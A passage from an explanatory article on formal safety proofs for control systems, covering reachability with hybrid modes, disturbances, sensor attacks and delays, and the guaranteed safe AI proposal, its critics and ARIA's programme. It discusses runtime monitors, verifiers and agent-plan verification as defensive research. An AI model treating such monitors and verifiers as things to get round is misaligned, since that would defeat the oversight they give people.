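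Two papers from November 2026 relax the need for a single constant. *Gaussian Process Data-Driven Hamiltonian for Probabilistic Safe Set Construction* uses a statistical model whose uncertainty varies across states, and proves that its safe sets lie inside the true ones with a chosen probability. It recovers more of the true set than the 2025 method, even when that method has the correct constant. *Data-Driven Hamiltonian Under Parametric Uncertainty* assumes instead that the dynamics are linear in some unknown parameters. Its bound on H holds at all states with probability at least 1 − δ. For a lunar lander with six state variables, a neural network solved the equation, so the evidence for the final safe set comes from simulation.

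The proof still depends on the first premise, that the data are informative about places where nobody has driven. A patch of ice between two measured stretches of road can violate any assumption that grip changes gradually.

### Contacts and changes of mode

A hybrid system switches abruptly between modes, each with its own equations, for example when a robot's foot lands. In *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis for Hybrid Systems with Controlled and Forced Transitions*, Borquez, Peng and colleagues (2023) give each mode i its own value function Vᵢ. The controller may choose a *controlled* transition, such as a change of gait, while a *forced* transition happens when the state leaves the region where the mode applies.

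For a safety problem, with the signs used here, the equation inside that region is

min{ l − Vᵢ, max{ ∂Vᵢ/∂t + Hᵢ, max_j Vⱼ(Rᵢⱼ(x), t) − Vᵢ } } = 0,

where Rᵢⱼ(x) is the state just after a switch from mode i to mode j. The inner maximum compares staying in the mode with the best available switch. Outside the region the system has to switch, so Vᵢ equals the highest value among the modes it can enter, or the lowest if the environment decides.

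Suppose the last 30 m of road before the wall are wet and the rest is dry. On the wet part the car needs v²/4 metres to stop, so it must enter at less than about 11 m/s. Slowing to that speed from 20 m/s takes 35 m on the dry part. The car needs 65 m in total, compared with 50 m on a dry road and 100 m on a wet one.

The computing time grows with the square of the number of modes and exponentially with the number of state variables. For a one-legged jumping robot with four state variables, Borquez and colleagues needed 7.5 minutes, about half as long as an earlier iterative method. They also used the approach to choose gaits for a real four-legged robot. Robots with many possible contacts are harder. If each of ten contact points can be open or closed, there are 1,024 modes and about a million pairs to consider. The engineer must also know where the switches happen, and this information is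 missing when, for example, a driver doesn't know where the road is icy.

### Whether disturbances stay within their bounds

Nobody can show that a gust will never exceed the largest one on record. Widening the disturbance bound allows for stronger gusts, but it also lengthens the stopping distance until no distance is safe (section 1). At 20 m/s, the car needs 100 m to stop if the disturbance can reach 3 m/s² and 200 m if it can reach 4 m/s².

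Probabilistic reachability replaces the worst disturbance with an average. With discrete time steps, let P(x) be the lowest achievable probability of failure before the horizon. P is 1 in the failure set, and elsewhere

P(x) = min over u of the average of P(x⁺),

where the average runs over the possible disturbances and P(x⁺) refers to the time that remains after the step. The engineer then accepts the states where P is below some tolerance. Rare, enormous gusts no longer empty the safe set, because they contribute little to the average.

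The result depends on how disturbances vary over time, as it did in the random simulations in section 1. The table shows the distance at which the car, braking fully from 20 m/s, fails in at most 1 per cent of runs.

| Assumption about d, between −1 and 1 | Distance needed |
|---|---|
| anything within the bounds | 50 m, with no failures |
| uniformly random, constant during a run | 49.8 m |
| uniformly random, new value every tenth of a second | about 42 m |

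An engineer who wrongly makes the last assumption leaves the car 8 m less room than it needs. Probabilities also describe another driver or an attacker poorly, because either may react to the car.

Statistical methods that learn from samples avoid choosing a distribution. *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (2026) makes no assumptions about the dynamics and calibrates its error bounds on observed data. However, *On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability* (2026) points out that a conformal set need not be close to the full reachable set, even if it contains a new sample with the required probability. The states it leaves out may be the unsafe ones.

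Worst-case analysis is the better choice when a disturbance has a firm physical limit, such as the thrust of a motor. Any finite bound on weather is a judgement about probability, so it is more honest to state the chance that the bound fails.

### Whether the controller has the true state

Sensors give estimates. If the distance reading can be wrong by 2 m and the speed reading by 1 m/s, a car that appears to be travelling at 20 m/s may be travelling at 21 m/s and be 2 m closer to the wall than measured. To be sure of stopping in time, it needs a distance reading of at least 57.1 m, compared with 50 m if the readings were exact.

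Neural networks that estimate the state from images are a harder case, because tiny changes to the image can cause large errors. *GUARDIAN* (Rober, Rose and How, 2026) presents a safety filter that assumes an attacker can change each number in the network's input by at most ε. At every step, CROWN, the tool also used to bound neural controllers, bounds the network's output over all the original inputs that the attacker could have altered to produce the observed one. The filter then widens these bounds by the network's error on unaltered inputs, which gives a box that contains the true state.

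The filter accepts a proposed action only if V would remain safe from every state in the box, under every disturbance. Otherwise it applies the action whose worst case over the box is best. Rober and colleagues prove that this keeps the true state safe if, near the boundary of the safe set, the same direction of control helps at every state in the box, and the box is small enough for this to apply. An obstacle straight ahead can violate the first condition, since some states in the box may require a left turn and others a right turn. The theorem covers a single control input, but the filter can handle a system that splits into single-input parts.

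In one simulation, an aircraft taxied at 5 m/s on a runway whose edges were 10 m from the centreline. An attack with ε = 0.021 steered it off the runway, but with GUARDIAN it stayed on. For about 3 m, the box extended beyond the safe set, and the filter commanded the sharpest turn available. All 100,000 sampled trajectories consistent with the observations remained safe. In another simulation, a vehicle estimated its position from its distances to four landmarks. Some runs left the permitted area with an ordinary reachability filter, but none did with GUARDIAN, which also became more cautious where the landmarks gave poor information.

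These results strongly support the design but not its use with ordinary cameras. The runway images had only 8 × 16 pixels, and the larger networks needed for bigger images usually produce looser bounds. The proof also assumes a limit ε, fixed in advance, on how much each pixel can change. A sticker on the lens or unexpected glare can change a few pixels by far more than ε, and the estimate of the network's ordinary error holds only in conditions like those used to calibrate it.

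### Whether the failure set covers the harm

A proof that a car never touches the wall does not cover anything else the car might do, such as blocking an ambulance. Engineers can add more regions to the failure set. They can also handle some harms that depend on history by adding state variables, each of which adds a dimension to the grid. For example, if a part may run hot for at most two minutes, a timer turns that rule into a region of states.

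This does not help with a harm such as deception, which depends on what the deceived person believes and which there is no agreed way to measure. A classifier trained on labelled examples can be used in place of l, as in the filters for camera images, but then the proof covers only what the classifier labels as harm.

Automatically translating a rule from ordinary words into formal language has a similar weakness. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies on verifying the plans of language-model agents, found that such translations usually have correct grammar but often the wrong meaning. A verifier can then prove the wrong statement. The survey also cites a study of agents that carry out transactions, in which blocking most individually unsafe actions did not reliably lead to safe completion of the task.

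### Whether the control takes effect in time

Suppose that the brakes respond 0.3 seconds after the command, and that the car accelerates fully during the delay. Starting at 20 m/s with d = 1, it travels 6.3 m during the delay and reaches 21.8 m/s. It then needs another 59.4 m to stop, so the safe distance increases from 50 m to 65.7 m.

An engineer can account for a known delay by predicting the state at the time the command will take effect. Because of the disturbance, the prediction is a set of states, and the control has to be safe for all of them. The engineer can also store the commands that have not yet taken effect as extra state variables, but this increases the computation required.

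Computing time adds to the delay. In the runway test, GUARDIAN took an average of 0.032 seconds of each 0.1-second step on a desktop processor. That leaves ample room, but a proof must account for the longest possible computing time. A predictive filter can tolerate an occasional overrun by continuing the fallback plan it checked at the previous step, if a separate mechanism starts that plan on time.

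### Guaranteed safe AI

In 2024 David Dalrymple and co-authors proposed extending this kind of argument to advanced AI in general, under the name *guaranteed safe AI*. In their design, a *world model* describes mathematically how an AI system's outputs affect the world, a *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable, and a *verifier* produces a proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The world model takes the place of the dynamics and the safety specification takes the place of the failure set, so the proposal relies on the same assumptions about them, on a much larger scale.

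Critics have focused on the world model. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds objects that the approach only moves the problem, because someone still has to show that the model matches reality. Hatfield-Dodds would rather analyse specific threats directly. Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that strong guarantees against major AI threats are unlikely in the near term. One of Dickson's examples is the Perseverance Mars lander, whose software guarantee covered faults in the code but not a defective transistor or the landing itself.

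*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a defence of the proposal by one of its co-authors, argues that a model can be accurate without being exact. For example, the model may state only that a temperature stays below 50 degrees, and a proof that allows for every value below 50 remains valid. The guarantee can also be an upper limit on a probability rather than a certainty. While the system runs, a monitor compares observations with the model and switches to a cautious backup controller if they don't match. The main controller then has to be verified only for the next few steps, to ensure that the backup can still recover.

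This is a good reply to the demand for a perfect model, but it has the same drawbacks as in the car example. A model that allows for every possibility may permit no useful action, and a monitor may detect the wet road too late for any backup controller to stop the car. The defence gives the example of a table-tennis robot whose designers approximated the soft rubber of the bat with three extra springs. The approximation was good enough for the robot to beat most people, but it had no certified error bound. Nobody has shown how to obtain such a bound for a model of human society.

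The largest test of the proposal is a £59 million programme that Dalrymple designed and ARIA, a British government research agency, funds. The programme has moved away from physical machines. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that the agency had cancelled a planned phase of machine-learning research because general AI models were improving so fast that they would probably acquire the necessary skills anyway. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, the agency also dropped a second phase of applications to physical systems and made cybersecurity the priority, although existing projects would run to completion. Nora Ammann has replaced Dalrymple as director.

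In *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann's revised plan of May 2026 moves £18 million from machine learning to tools that let AI agents write and check proofs. Ammann also considers it less likely than before that countries will agree in time to deploy powerful AI only through verified "gatekeepers". Control of physical systems remains a later aim, and the programme is due to end in 2027. ARIA's *Funded projects* page lists active theoretical work on certifying AI agents and on supermartingale certificates, which are related to the barrier certificates for random disturbances.

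ARIA says it changed course because of the speed of AI progress and the urgency of cyberattacks, so the change is not evidence that proofs about physical systems are impossible. But the first premise is also easier to satisfy for software, because the verifier can work on the code that will run. Ammann cites an earlier American programme in which verified software, including the seL4 operating-system kernel, withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, one of them a crewed helicopter.
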